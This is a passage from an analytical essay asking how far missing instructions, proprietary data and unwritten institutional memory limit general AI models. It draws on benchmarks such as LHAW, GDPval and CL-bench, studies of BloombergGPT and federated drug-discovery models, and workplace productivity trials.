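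But the context figure appears to rest on only 12 variants, of which Opus 4.5 solved 11, compared with 49 variants that lacked a constraint. The type of context matters too. Pu and colleagues' examples include writing dates in a standard format and paying overtime at one and a half times the normal rate after 40 hours. A model that has read a lot of public text knows both conventions, but it would not know that the medical-equipment firm's sales director had promised the hospitals a price freeze. None of the context variants came from TheAgentCompany, whose simulated firm would be the natural place to test such knowledge. Opus 4.5 can evidently fill in common background, but the experiment barely tests how it copes when the missing facts are peculiar to one organisation.

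### Professional work with shorter instructions

OpenAI tried something similar outside programming with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test made up of 1,320 professional tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks came from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. On a subset of 220 tasks, they judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

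In one experiment, the team cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions and had particular trouble working out the context. These results can't be compared directly with the main scores because the team used an earlier version of the task set.

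GPT-5 still had the attached files. When the instructions left out which part of a file held the figures, it had to find them itself, which a more capable model might do easily. A client's unstated layout preference is harder to recover because it may not be in any file. The experiment mixes these two problems, so the drop in performance is partly due to GPT-5's limited skill at finding information it already had.

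GDPval also excludes much of the work for which access matters most. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. A reviewer from the same occupation also had to confirm that someone else in that occupation could complete each task with the material provided. This makes the comparison with human experts fair, but it rules out any task that depends on knowing a firm's past. GDPval therefore covers only work where access is not a problem, much as the ten-ability definition of AGI does.

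Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what a task requires often takes effort in real life, and they plan more interactive versions. But their expert graders rated 89 per cent of the tasks as well specified, with instructions about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. Professionals may therefore get fuller instructions than the coding agents in Kim and colleagues' data. Experts may also judge a written brief by what a good brief should contain, and forget how much they usually learn by asking around.

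Data on actual use covers many more tasks than an experiment can, but it doesn't hold the task fixed. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that, across tasks, 1 per cent more input to Claude was associated with 0.38 per cent more output, which means that twice as much input goes with about 30 per cent more output. This could mean that models produce more when they get more context, and that context is therefore the bottleneck.

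The correlation is weak evidence for that reading. Complicated jobs tend to need both long prompts and long answers, so the two would rise together even if extra context didn't improve the results. Longer answers also aren't necessarily better. The relationship explains less than a third of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.294), and the data leave out work that firms never sent to Claude because they couldn't assemble the material. To show that missing context is a bottleneck, someone would have to add context to the same task and find that the result improved.

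### Do stronger models lose less?

A stronger model might cope better with missing information because it guesses better or asks better questions. To see the effect of guessing, suppose a model solves a task with probability a when it has full instructions, and can manage without the missing part with probability g. If the two are independent, its score falls from a to a × g, a loss of a × (1 − g). A stronger model has a higher a, so it loses more points than a weaker one unless its g is also higher. Each model loses a fraction 1 − g of its original score.

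Kim and colleagues' results look roughly like this, with a similar g for every model. The strongest model lost twice as many points as the weakest, but all seven lost between 10 and 16 per cent of their original scores, and the better models didn't consistently lose a smaller share. In the two model families that had a larger and a smaller version, the larger version lost a smaller share overall, which suggests better guessing. But when Kim and colleagues removed only the sentence about what the program should do, the larger versions lost slightly more points than the smaller.

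If g stayed at its average of about 0.86, a future model that could solve every fully described problem would still fail about 14 per cent of those with realistically short descriptions, all because of missing information. This is an extrapolation from seven models, none of which is among the leading ones. Kim and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6, Opus 5 or Kimi K3, and Pu and colleagues tested even older models. A better model might raise g by reading the surrounding code more carefully and working out what its author intended, as far as the code contains that information.

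The five models that Pu and colleagues tested on MCP-Atlas also had similar scores when parts were missing, between 39 and 47 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, did slightly better than GPT-5.2.

The models differed far more in how often they asked for information. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked the simulated user a question in 81 per cent of trials, Sonnet 4.5 in 11 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Sonnet 4.5 had solved more of the original tasks than GPT-5.2, so its low rate of asking looks more like a habit from training, which is easier to change than a lack of ability.

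Even a sentence in the instructions can change how often a model asks questions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting in the session to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 trials on MCP-Atlas. When they described the user as a busy executive who should not be disturbed without good reason, it asked 124. The questions raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive. The average gain per question was larger with the executive, so the model may have been saving its questions for the facts that mattered most.

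In a shorter post about the project, also titled *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) argue that asking usually fails to restore the full score because an early gap can cause further failures once the agent has started work. Poor questions are a simpler explanation for at least part of the shortfall. Pu and colleagues had a language model judge the trials in which agents asked questions, and the most common fault was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38 per cent of these trials, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31 per cent. Across all the models, the judge found that agents asked too little in 26 per cent of these trials, and in 48 per cent of those where the agent failed the task. A model that asked better questions could probably recover more of the lost score.

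The simulated user made recovery easier in some ways, because it always had the answer, replied at once and had no reason to hide anything. But it was less helpful than a good colleague, who might mention something important without being asked. An agent would learn about the price freeze only if it asked about past promises, with no sign that there had been any, and the sales director remembered the phone call.

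## How much does proprietary data add to a general model?

The experiments in the last section removed part of a user's request and left the agent's files in place. A company's private records are another matter, because a model may never have seen them at all. A firm can put such records to use with a model in three ways:

- Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. A developer can add private documents to the collection.
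- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set. A firm might use a few thousand of its own documents, or examples that its staff have labelled.
- Reading happens while the model does a task. The firm puts documents in the prompt or lets the model search for them, and the model itself does not change.

The value of private data also depends on whether it teaches a general pattern or records a particular fact. Ten thousand old supply contracts would teach a model how such contracts usually deal with late delivery, but so would other firms' contracts, textbooks and court judgments. The hospital group's order history can't be replaced this way, because nothing else records what the hospitals bought last March. The same file can do both, since a thousand customers' order histories together show how hospitals' buying changes with the seasons, and each is also the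 only record of one customer's purchases.

### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, which sells financial news and data, made the best-known attempt to build private data into a model from the start. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with 50 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team combined 363 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on an open alternative, estimates that the training took 650,000 hours of GPU time and cost $2.67 million.

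Little of this text was secret. Web pages made up 42 per cent of the collection, and Bloomberg's own news and analysis only 0.7 per cent. Company filings, at 2 per cent, are public and came mostly from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's online database. Bloomberg also used news it had bought and documents available only to its subscribers, but much of its contribution was selecting and cleaning material that others could in principle have collected.

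Wu and colleagues tested how well several models predicted new financial documents, and BloombergGPT had its biggest lead on filings. They think this is because filings are usually PDFs, which ordinary training collections leave out. If so, the biggest gain came from preparing public documents that other developers had not prepared.

BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 points out of 100 on five public financial tasks, while the best of three open general models of its day averaged 54.4. The gap was wider on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, where BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and the best rival 35.8. In these tests, a model judges whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country, or whether it reflects well on a company's environmental and social policies.

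In another internal test, models had to identify the companies mentioned in a text and give their stock ticker symbols. BloombergGPT averaged 64.8 points, against 58.8 for the next best, a general model called OPT. But on social media posts, which often already include the symbols, OPT scored higher, 70.6 to 67.3. Much of BloombergGPT's advantage apparently came from better recall of companies' symbols, which anyone can look up.

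### The comparison with GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the BloombergGPT paper. A few months later, researchers from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan tested GPT-4 on the same five public tasks in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper rather than running the model, so small differences between the two models' scores mean little. The last column gives the best result they list for a smaller model trained specifically for the task.

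| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. A bank in 2023 would fairly clearly have got better results on most of them by renting a general model than by spending millions on pretraining. A purpose-built model also dates quickly. Bloomberg's financial text stopped in July 2022, and *FinGPT* points out that updating such a model means paying to train it again.

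The comparison is much weaker as a measure of what Bloomberg's data added. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger, in which case a model of GPT-4's size with Bloomberg's data might have done better still. Measuring the data's value would require training the same model with and without it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which could have included the filings or even the test questions. Li and colleagues also had no results for Bloomberg's internal tasks, where BloombergGPT's lead had been widest.

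General models are also trained on specialist data. In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes how a leading laboratory that has already used nearly all the open web may get a model to say sensible things about a niche in healthcare or finance. Its researchers find or generate large amounts of data for that niche, then clean and rephrase it. If Ng is right, part of a new model's apparent generality comes from many such efforts. When a general model beats a specialist one, it may still have needed specialist data, with its developer finding a substitute for the data the specialist model used.

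### What fine-tuning adds

Small specialised models still did much better than GPT-4 on headlines and on names in agreements. They also scored 56 points to GPT-4's 47 at identifying how two parties or things named in a company filing are related, a task BloombergGPT had not attempted. These models were far less capable in general, but they had trained on many labelled examples of the exact task.

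For finding names, that advantage depended on training with similar documents. An old-fashioned statistical model scored 83 when trained on similar financial agreements, but the same kind of model scored only 17 when trained on a general collection, which was worse than GPT-4 with no examples.

The examples taught the labelling convention, among other things. Wu and colleagues give an invented headline in which Bloomberg reports that "Mr. Musk" has added features to Twitter. A model could mark Bloomberg as an organisation or mark only the companies that the story is about, and it could mark the person's name as "Musk" or "Mr. Musk". The right choices depend on what the person who ordered the labels wanted, which financial expertise would not reveal.

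A firm can explain a convention to a model instead of training the model on it. GPT-4's score for finding names rose from 36 to 57 when its prompt included 20 worked examples. It still scored far below the specialised model, though fuller written rules might have helped, and a more capable model might have followed them better. Greater generality probably reduces the need for fine-tuning where a page of instructions can replace thousands of labelled examples. It helps less where staff apply a rule consistently but cannot state it.

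### MELLODDY and ten drug companies

Language models can learn a great deal about finance from public text. Drug discovery is harder for a general model because firms keep many of the relevant measurements private. An AI can't learn how a compound behaved in a laboratory test from a general description of chemistry, unless the underlying pattern is simple enough to predict.

In the MELLODDY project, ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a shared model to predict such behaviour from a compound's structure. They used federated learning. In each round, every company trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, so no company sees another's compounds. The coordinator combines the changes and sends back an updated model for the next round.

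Secrecy made even the test hard to design. If one company trains the model on a molecule almost identical to one in another company's test set, the model will look better than it is. The usual remedy is to compare all the molecules and put similar ones either all in the training set or all in the test set. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies could not fully compare their molecules, because even the fact that two firms are working on similar ones is commercially sensitive.

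*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review of the field, reports that the ten companies' data included more than 2.6 billion measurements covering over 21 million compounds and 40,000 laboratory tests. All ten companies got a better model than they had built alone, but the gains were modest. The shared model closed 4 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect score at one type of prediction and 2 per cent at the other. For a model that scores 0.70 out of 1, closing 4 per cent of the gap would raise the score to about 0.71. Another measure, which reflects how many compounds a model can make confident predictions about, improved more, by a median of 12 per cent.

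Every company in the comparison already had private data, about 260 million measurements each on average, so this result does not show that private data adds little. MELLODDY measured how much nine other companies' records add to a company's own, not how much all ten companies' records would add to a model trained only on public data, which is what an outside developer of general AI would start with. The records also fitted together imperfectly because firms use different terms and design their tests differently, and the review warns that federated learning does not remove those differences.

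### Private protein structures

A later project came closer to measuring what an outside developer lacks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with the molecules attached to it. Academic researchers trained an open version, OpenFold3, on public data. Most of that data comes from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of more than 240,000 experimentally determined structures. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 of these structures contain an approved or experimental drug.

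Drug companies have many more drug-related protein structures than the public archive. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* reproduces a *Nature* passage in which John Karanicolas of AbbVie says his company's records hold exactly what the public archive lacks. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda together fine-tuned OpenFold3 on 20,167 of their private structures, which roughly tripled the drug-related examples available to the model.

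They too used federated learning. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, each company ran 16 powerful processors for almost a month, and the coordinator combined their updates after every ten training steps. In each round, the coordinator had to wait for the slowest company. Before starting, the five companies had to agree on a common format, minimum quality standards and a way to divide the data for testing.

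The fine-tuned model then predicted 1,056 private structures that the companies had held back. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports results on two measures:

| Measure | OpenFold3 before | After joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Good prediction of how the protein and molecule fit together | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Molecule in the correct position | 28.9% | 46.8% |

These gains are far bigger than MELLODDY's, probably because the starting model had been trained on so few comparable examples. A better public model would have closed part of the gap without private data. Boltz-2, a rival public model, scored about 40 per cent on the test, according to Inc. Russia. Apheris puts the shared model's lead over the strongest public model at 10 or 11 points. Private structures might improve Boltz-2 as well.

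Apheris runs the platform on which the companies trained the model, so it has an interest in the result. According to Inc. Russia, the work has not been peer reviewed and independent researchers cannot freely test the model. The test structures came from the same five companies as the training structures, so some of the gain may come from training on the proteins and families of molecules those companies study most, and may not carry over to a new target. That matters less to the companies, which want good predictions for their own projects. Apheris also says that the model got better at predicting how proteins attach to one another, without being trained to do so. If independent tests confirm this, the model learned something more general than patterns specific to the five companies' data.

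Other companies are making similar arrangements. Eli Lilly lets outside firms use some of its models in return for training on their data, and five firms are testing joint training for antibodies and other biological drugs, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. In September 2026, four companies began another project to predict how tightly a molecule binds. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* emphasises the many molecules the companies have tested and found not to bind, results that model developers can rarely get in bulk. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* finds that companies are often unwilling to share data even on failed compounds. Such data is useful for checking an AI's suggestions as well as for training it.

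### Can anyone make the data again?

A drug company can keep its measurements secret, but it can't stop others from making the same ones, and researchers have started to publish theirs. The University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026) announces images of 699 compounds attached to a protein from the virus EV-A71, and binding strengths for 601 of them. This is one of the largest public collections for a single protein, but it has less than 4 per cent as many structures as the five companies used. LIGAND-AI, a partnership led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium, plans to cover thousands of human proteins and publish the data, according to EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data*.

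A better method could also reduce the need for data. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, reports that its system IsoDDE predicts binding better than Boltz-2. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose laboratory at Columbia University worked on the joint training of OpenFold3, told Scientific American that he was especially impressed by IsoDDE's predictions for molecules very different from those it had trained on. He took this as a sign that Isomorphic had done "something pretty novel". But the results come from the company's own report, and outsiders can't rule out that better data explains part of them.

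Private measurements of nature are hard to replace now, but they may lose value as public laboratories and better models catch up. Records of what people did are different because no experiment can recover the hospital group's past orders or a bank's reason for refusing a particular loan in 2019.

### Reading private documents

The question-answering task in the finance comparison shows how greater capability helps when a model already has the right document. Each test supplies text and at least one table from a company's earnings report, then asks a series of questions that require calculation. BloombergGPT answered 43 per cent correctly, GPT-4 76 per cent, members of the public 47 per cent and experts 89 per cent. All of them worked from the same reports, so their scores differed largely because some used the reports better than others.

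A model can also get more from the same page by reasoning carefully. On a related set of single questions, Li and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy from 69 to 78 per cent by having it work through each problem step by step. This gain is consistent with the limit from information theory, because the reports already contained the necessary figures.

Earnings reports are public, so some may have been in GPT-4's training data. The software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro offers a cleaner test because its tasks use companies' commercial code as well as public programs. A model can read the commercial code during the task but is unlikely to have trained on it. If a model does worse on the commercial tasks, it may be because it trained on some of the public programs, or because the commercial tasks are harder. The comparison can also understate the effect of this training. OpenAI estimated in July 2026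 that about 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken, and any that reject correct answers would lower the public score.

Spider 2.0 and BEAVER test a similar ability by asking a model to turn questions in ordinary English into queries on the kind of databases companies use. If a model fails with access to the database, it already has the data. It may lack skill, or an explanation of what the company means by a column heading.

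### When generality makes private data worth more

The formula from the last section, a × (1 − g), helps separate these cases. Here a is a model's success rate with all the information, and g is its chance of managing without the private data. A more general model has a higher a, so whether private data becomes more or less valuable to it depends on how g changes.

With pattern data, g can rise as models learn more from public sources. Suppose a better model raises a from 0.5 to 0.9 and g from 0.3 to 0.9. The private data then adds 9 percentage points to the success rate, down from 35. Much of BloombergGPT's training text is probably pattern data, as are labelled examples that teach a convention somebody could write down. The value of private protein structures is shrinking more slowly, because public examples are still scarce.

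Greater generality doesn't help a model guess a particular fact that leaves no public trace. If a firm has to choose between four equally likely contract terms, any model without access to the firm's records has a 25% chance of guessing the right one. For a model that gets the rest of the task right 50% of the time, knowing the term raises the overall success rate by about 38 percentage points. For a model that gets the rest right 90% of the time, the gain is about 68 points, because fewer mistakes elsewhere spoil the result. Greater generality therefore tends to lower the value of private data for pretraining and for much fine-tuning, and to raise the value of private records that a model can read while it works.

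Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use an economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* to argue that as AI makes more kinds of work cheap, earnings will move to whatever is still scarce, including reliable records against which people can check an AI's output. They have not measured this shift, and their model includes an opposing force, as they expect experts to turn more and more of their experience into training data. A company that turns its records into training data may likewise make its advantage easier to copy, at least where a model mainly learns a pattern from those records.

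## Can an institution's memory be handed to an AI?

A firm can let a model read every file it owns and still leave out much of what its staff know. Institutional memory comes in roughly three kinds, which differ in how easily a newcomer, human or machine, can acquire them:

- Some of it is written but scattered. Somebody recorded it, but not where a newcomer would look. The medical-equipment firm's accounts may show a refund for the faulty pumps, with nothing to connect it to the hospital group's contract.
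- Some is unwritten but sayable. Somebody knows it and could explain it in a minute if asked. The sales director's promise of a price freeze is an example.
- The rest is what people learn only by doing the work. A technician who has repaired hundreds of pumps may recognise a failing bearing by its sound, and a written description would not teach a trainee to do the same.

An institution can hand over more of its memory than it has written down, because people's work can leave records. A call centre may have no written guide to how its best agents calm angry customers, but thousands of transcripts show them doing it.

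In *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, Avini and Trez (2026) list places where institutional knowledge is found, including chat threads, voice notes and the margins of sales proposals. A phrase such as "qualified opportunity", they note, can also mean something specific to one firm. They claim that most of what makes organisations effective is tacit and undocumented, but they don't measure that share, and theirs is a position paper with ties to a vendor.

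### What organisations lose when they forget

Economists have estimated what institutional memory is worth by studying factories that lost some of it. Workers usually need fewer hours for each ship or aircraft as they build more of them, and the traditional measure of this experience is the total number a factory has ever built. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed for experience to fade. In simplified form, their model is:

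K(t) = λ × K(t−1) + q(t)

K is the stock of experience, q is the month's output, and λ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The estimated value of λ was about 0.75, based on data from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3 per cent of its experience left after a year.

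Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, applied a similar model to Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. He estimated that Lockheed kept about 96 per cent of its experience each month, which means it lost about 39 per cent over a year. This helps explain why the labour needed to build each aircraft rose again after Lockheed cut production.

Losing experience raises costs by much less than these percentages suggest. If each doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20 per cent, losing 39 per cent of that experience would add about 17 per cent to the labour per unit, and losing 97 per cent would triple it. The shipyard figure is probably also too high, because *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used new data and found much slower forgetting.

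The shipyards also offer some evidence on how knowledge transfers between yards. Yards that opened later were more productive from the start than the early ones had been, but once running, they did not seem to benefit from what other yards were learning. Perhaps new yards could adopt plans and methods that contained the early yards' main lessons, while later improvements depended more on local circumstances.

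An AI that kept a permanent record would still have it after people left, which gives firms a reason to want one. How much this would help is unclear, because these estimates cover everything that makes an experienced workforce faster, including manual skill and teams' familiarity with working together. They don't show how much of the lost experience anyone could have recorded.

### An assistant that learned from the best agents

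The best evidence that a model can pick up unwritten practice comes from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by text chat for a business-software company. The company introduced an assistant, based on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during live chats. The assistant's developer had trained it further on the company's past chats, using data on which chats had gone well and which agents were top performers.

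Agents received the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those who were still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30 per cent more, while the most skilled and experienced became slightly faster and gave slightly worse service.

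Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond infer that the assistant spread the best agents' practices to everyone else. That would explain why agents who already used those practices gained so little. The weaker agents' messages also came to resemble those of the stronger ones. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it.

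Agents gained most on moderately rare problems, which they had seldom met themselves but which appeared often enough in the company's records for the model to learn from. They gained less on the rarest problems, because the model had few examples of those either. The price freeze happened only once, and the model has no examples of it.

However, the study does not isolate the value of the company's memory, because it compared agents who had the assistant with agents who had no AI. A general model that had never seen the company's chats might also have helped novices by suggesting polite wording and the usual troubleshooting steps. The changes in the agents' messages suggest that the chats mattered, but they don't show how much.

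Customer support also suits this method unusually well. Nearly all of the work happens in the chat window, so transcripts record both what the customer said and what the agent did. The company knew how each chat ended, too. A sales director's negotiations leave a much less complete record, and it may take years to learn whether a concession was wise.

### Experienced developers and novice biologists

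Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, got the opposite result with software developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, they recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. It increased their time by 19 per cent, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

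METR named implicit knowledge of the code base as one factor that probably slowed the developers down. The maintainers of a mature project know which parts are fragile and which odd-looking lines are there for a reason, but much of this isn't in the code. The AI tools often suggested changes that ignored this knowledge, and the developers spent time checking and correcting the suggestions. METR also named the developers' deep familiarity with their projects, their over-optimism about AI, the size and complexity of the code, and the tools' unreliability. It did not isolate the effect of implicit knowledge, so its share of the 19 per cent slowdown is unknown.

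The comparison was also a hard test for AI, because the people working without it already had the memory the tools lacked. A newcomer to the same project might have gained a lot from the tools, as the novice support agents did.

METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), gives some reason to think the slowdown was temporary. Ten of the original developers took part again with newer tools, and METR estimated that AI cut the time they spent on tasks by 18 per cent. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The estimates may well be too low, because between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks developers were probably getting more benefit from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its new data weak evidence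 of the size of the increase.

If the later estimate for the returning developers is roughly right, they went from losing time with AI to saving it without anyone first writing down what they knew. Better tools can read more of a project and infer more of its conventions, and developers may also have learned which tasks to give them. If either explains the change, the limit METR found in 2025 was partly due to the tools' capability or the developers' habits.

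Better instructions may help less with knowledge that people learn by doing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory procedures with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

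So few people finished in either group that this measure could hardly have detected a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from moderate harm to large benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025, so stronger models might do better, particularly if they could watch the novices work.

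This trial tested whether a model could pass knowledge to people, which is the reverse of this section's question. It is still relevant to bench skill, because a model that had learned such skill from text should have been able to coach novices through more of the work.

### How the routes work and where they fail

The commonest way to give a model institutional memory is to let it search the firm's documents while it works:

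1. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. It adds those passages to the model's prompt, and the model uses them in its answer.

This works well when the text containing the answer resembles the question. But a search for the hospital group's renewal price would probably not find a refund for pumps. A more capable agent could search several times, follow the customer's number from the contract to the accounts, notice the refund and look into what happened afterwards. General ability therefore helps a lot with memory that is written down but scattered across records. If nobody recorded the promise, searching can at most give the agent a reason to ask someone about it.

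Another route is to keep notes for the model. Staff can write a file of instructions, or an agent can record what it learned at the end of one session and read it at the start of the next. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, describes a coding agent working without such notes at a large firm. The agent guesses at a convention and gets it wrong, the user corrects it, and then it runs into the next unwritten rule. Each failed attempt also uses up context, which can make the agent's later work worse.

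Notes can also do harm. Bakal cites Liu and colleagues, who found that instruction files reduced agents' running time by 28 per cent, and Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that such files lowered success rates and raised costs by more than 20 per cent. Both may be right, because they measured different outcomes, and an agent with a file may finish sooner but also follow bad advice. Notes go out of date, and an agent that writes down a mistaken lesson will repeat the mistake every time it reads the note.

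Bakal proposes dividing a firm's knowledge into small packages, each setting out a job's purpose, steps, tools and rules, and a test that the result has to pass. His employer, Yahoo, wrote 87 of them. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. Bakal concludes that the obstacle is how firms organise their knowledge, not the ability of the models. But the savings are the engineers' own estimates, and he would need to test the same packages with weaker and stronger models to separate the effect of organisation from that of model ability. The method also requires someone to know and write down everything in the packages.

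A firm can skip the search and put all the relevant documents into the prompt. Some models accept a million tokens, or a couple of thousand pages, so this is practical for one customer's file or one project. The model may still overlook a rule on page 700, and the firm pays for it to read everything again with each new task.

Fine-tuning trains the model itself on the documents. It suits stable habits, such as the house style of a contract, better than facts that change. If the firm replaces the price freeze with a discount, it must find a way to remove the old promise from the model as well as add the new one. A model trained on salary records may reveal them to people who have no right to see them, whereas a search tool can check each reader's permissions. Further training can also damage the model's other skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

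A system with continual learning could acquire some of what people learn only by doing, provided it did the work and saw the results. It would also have to decide which experiences to learn from, so that a single customer's odd request did not become company policy.

Recent results suggest that AI agents have some ability to learn from experience. In the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests this over long tasks, all five models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher in their second trial. Claude Opus 5 went from 42.2 to 47.7 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5 from 27.0 to 40.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 27.8 to 33.2. Sonnet 5 used more than twice as many tokens in its second trial, which may explain some of its gain. But GPT-5.6 Luna gained 5 points with only 2 per cent more tokens, so extra tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The scores don't show whether the agents learned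 lessons that would carry over to other work or mainly benefited from another try.

### Learning new rules from supplied text

A model that has the right documents still has to learn from them. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Experts invented material (such as a fictional country's legal system), altered real material, or chose specialised material that models were unlikely to have seen. The documents contained everything needed for the tasks, and without them a model solved fewer than 1 per cent.

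With the text, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2 per cent on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1 per cent. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5.1, scored 18.1 per cent. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer added only 2.5 percentage points.

These scores make the models look worse at learning than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every check. The average task has 16.6 checks. If a model passed each check 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. Real checks are not independent, but GPT-5.1 could have learned most of the rules and still scored 23.7 per cent. Whether learning most of the rules is good enough depends on the job, since a contract that breaks the price freeze is bad even if the rest of it is excellent.

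In one task, for example, the documents described the software for an imaginary fleet of delivery drones, and a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, which did not exist. But its alternative plan omitted the compulsory airspace request and didn't fill in which drone to use or where to send it. The response met two of the task's four grading criteria.

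Dou and colleagues found that each model had ignored something in the text in more than half of its failures and had misapplied something in at least 60 per cent, though a failure could include both. All the models did worse with longer inputs. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined the same benchmark and traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements to the supplied material. Most were stated explicitly, and only 0.4 per cent could not be derived from the text. Twelve existing methods for helping models use such material did little better than giving them the full text.

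The models failed because of limited capability: they had access to what they needed but did not use all of it. Better models could therefore fix these failures without firms sharing more.

Performance also depended on the kind of rule. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent of tasks that involved looking up and applying written regulations, but only 16.8 per cent of those that required finding a pattern in observational records. Finding an organisation's unwritten rules is more like the second task. For example, a firm may never have written down that it forgives late payment by public hospitals, although its ledgers show that it always does.

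Company records are also messier than the documents in this test, which experts had organised so that nothing was missing. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test that is closer to ordinary conditions, with 405 tasks that depend on everyday messages, fragmented notes and traces of people's activity, spread over time. An AI given a firm's chat threads would face much the same material.

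### Recording people at work

If the documents don't contain what staff know, an employer can try to record the staff at work. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta planned to capture the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of employees in the United States to train AI agents. Such recordings can show how people move between programs, which steps they skip and what they do when a form rejects an entry. Few manuals contain this, and many employees would struggle to describe it. Some outsiders also try to buy such records.

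Recordings capture the routines people repeat on a screen much better than the reasoning behind them. A log might show that the sales director opened the hospital group's file, paused and left the price unchanged. A model could learn from it that she leaves prices unchanged, but not that she had made a promise, or when the promise ends. Asking her would be quicker and more accurate than watching her for three years. The call-centre transcripts were more useful because they contained the conversation as well as the outcome.

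Staff may also have good reason not to cooperate. In the customer-service study, the best agents' chats helped train the assistant, but those agents gained least from it. An employee who thinks the recordings will be used to replace her may do her real work by phone. Even if her firm requires her to use its software, it cannot easily make her explain what she knows.

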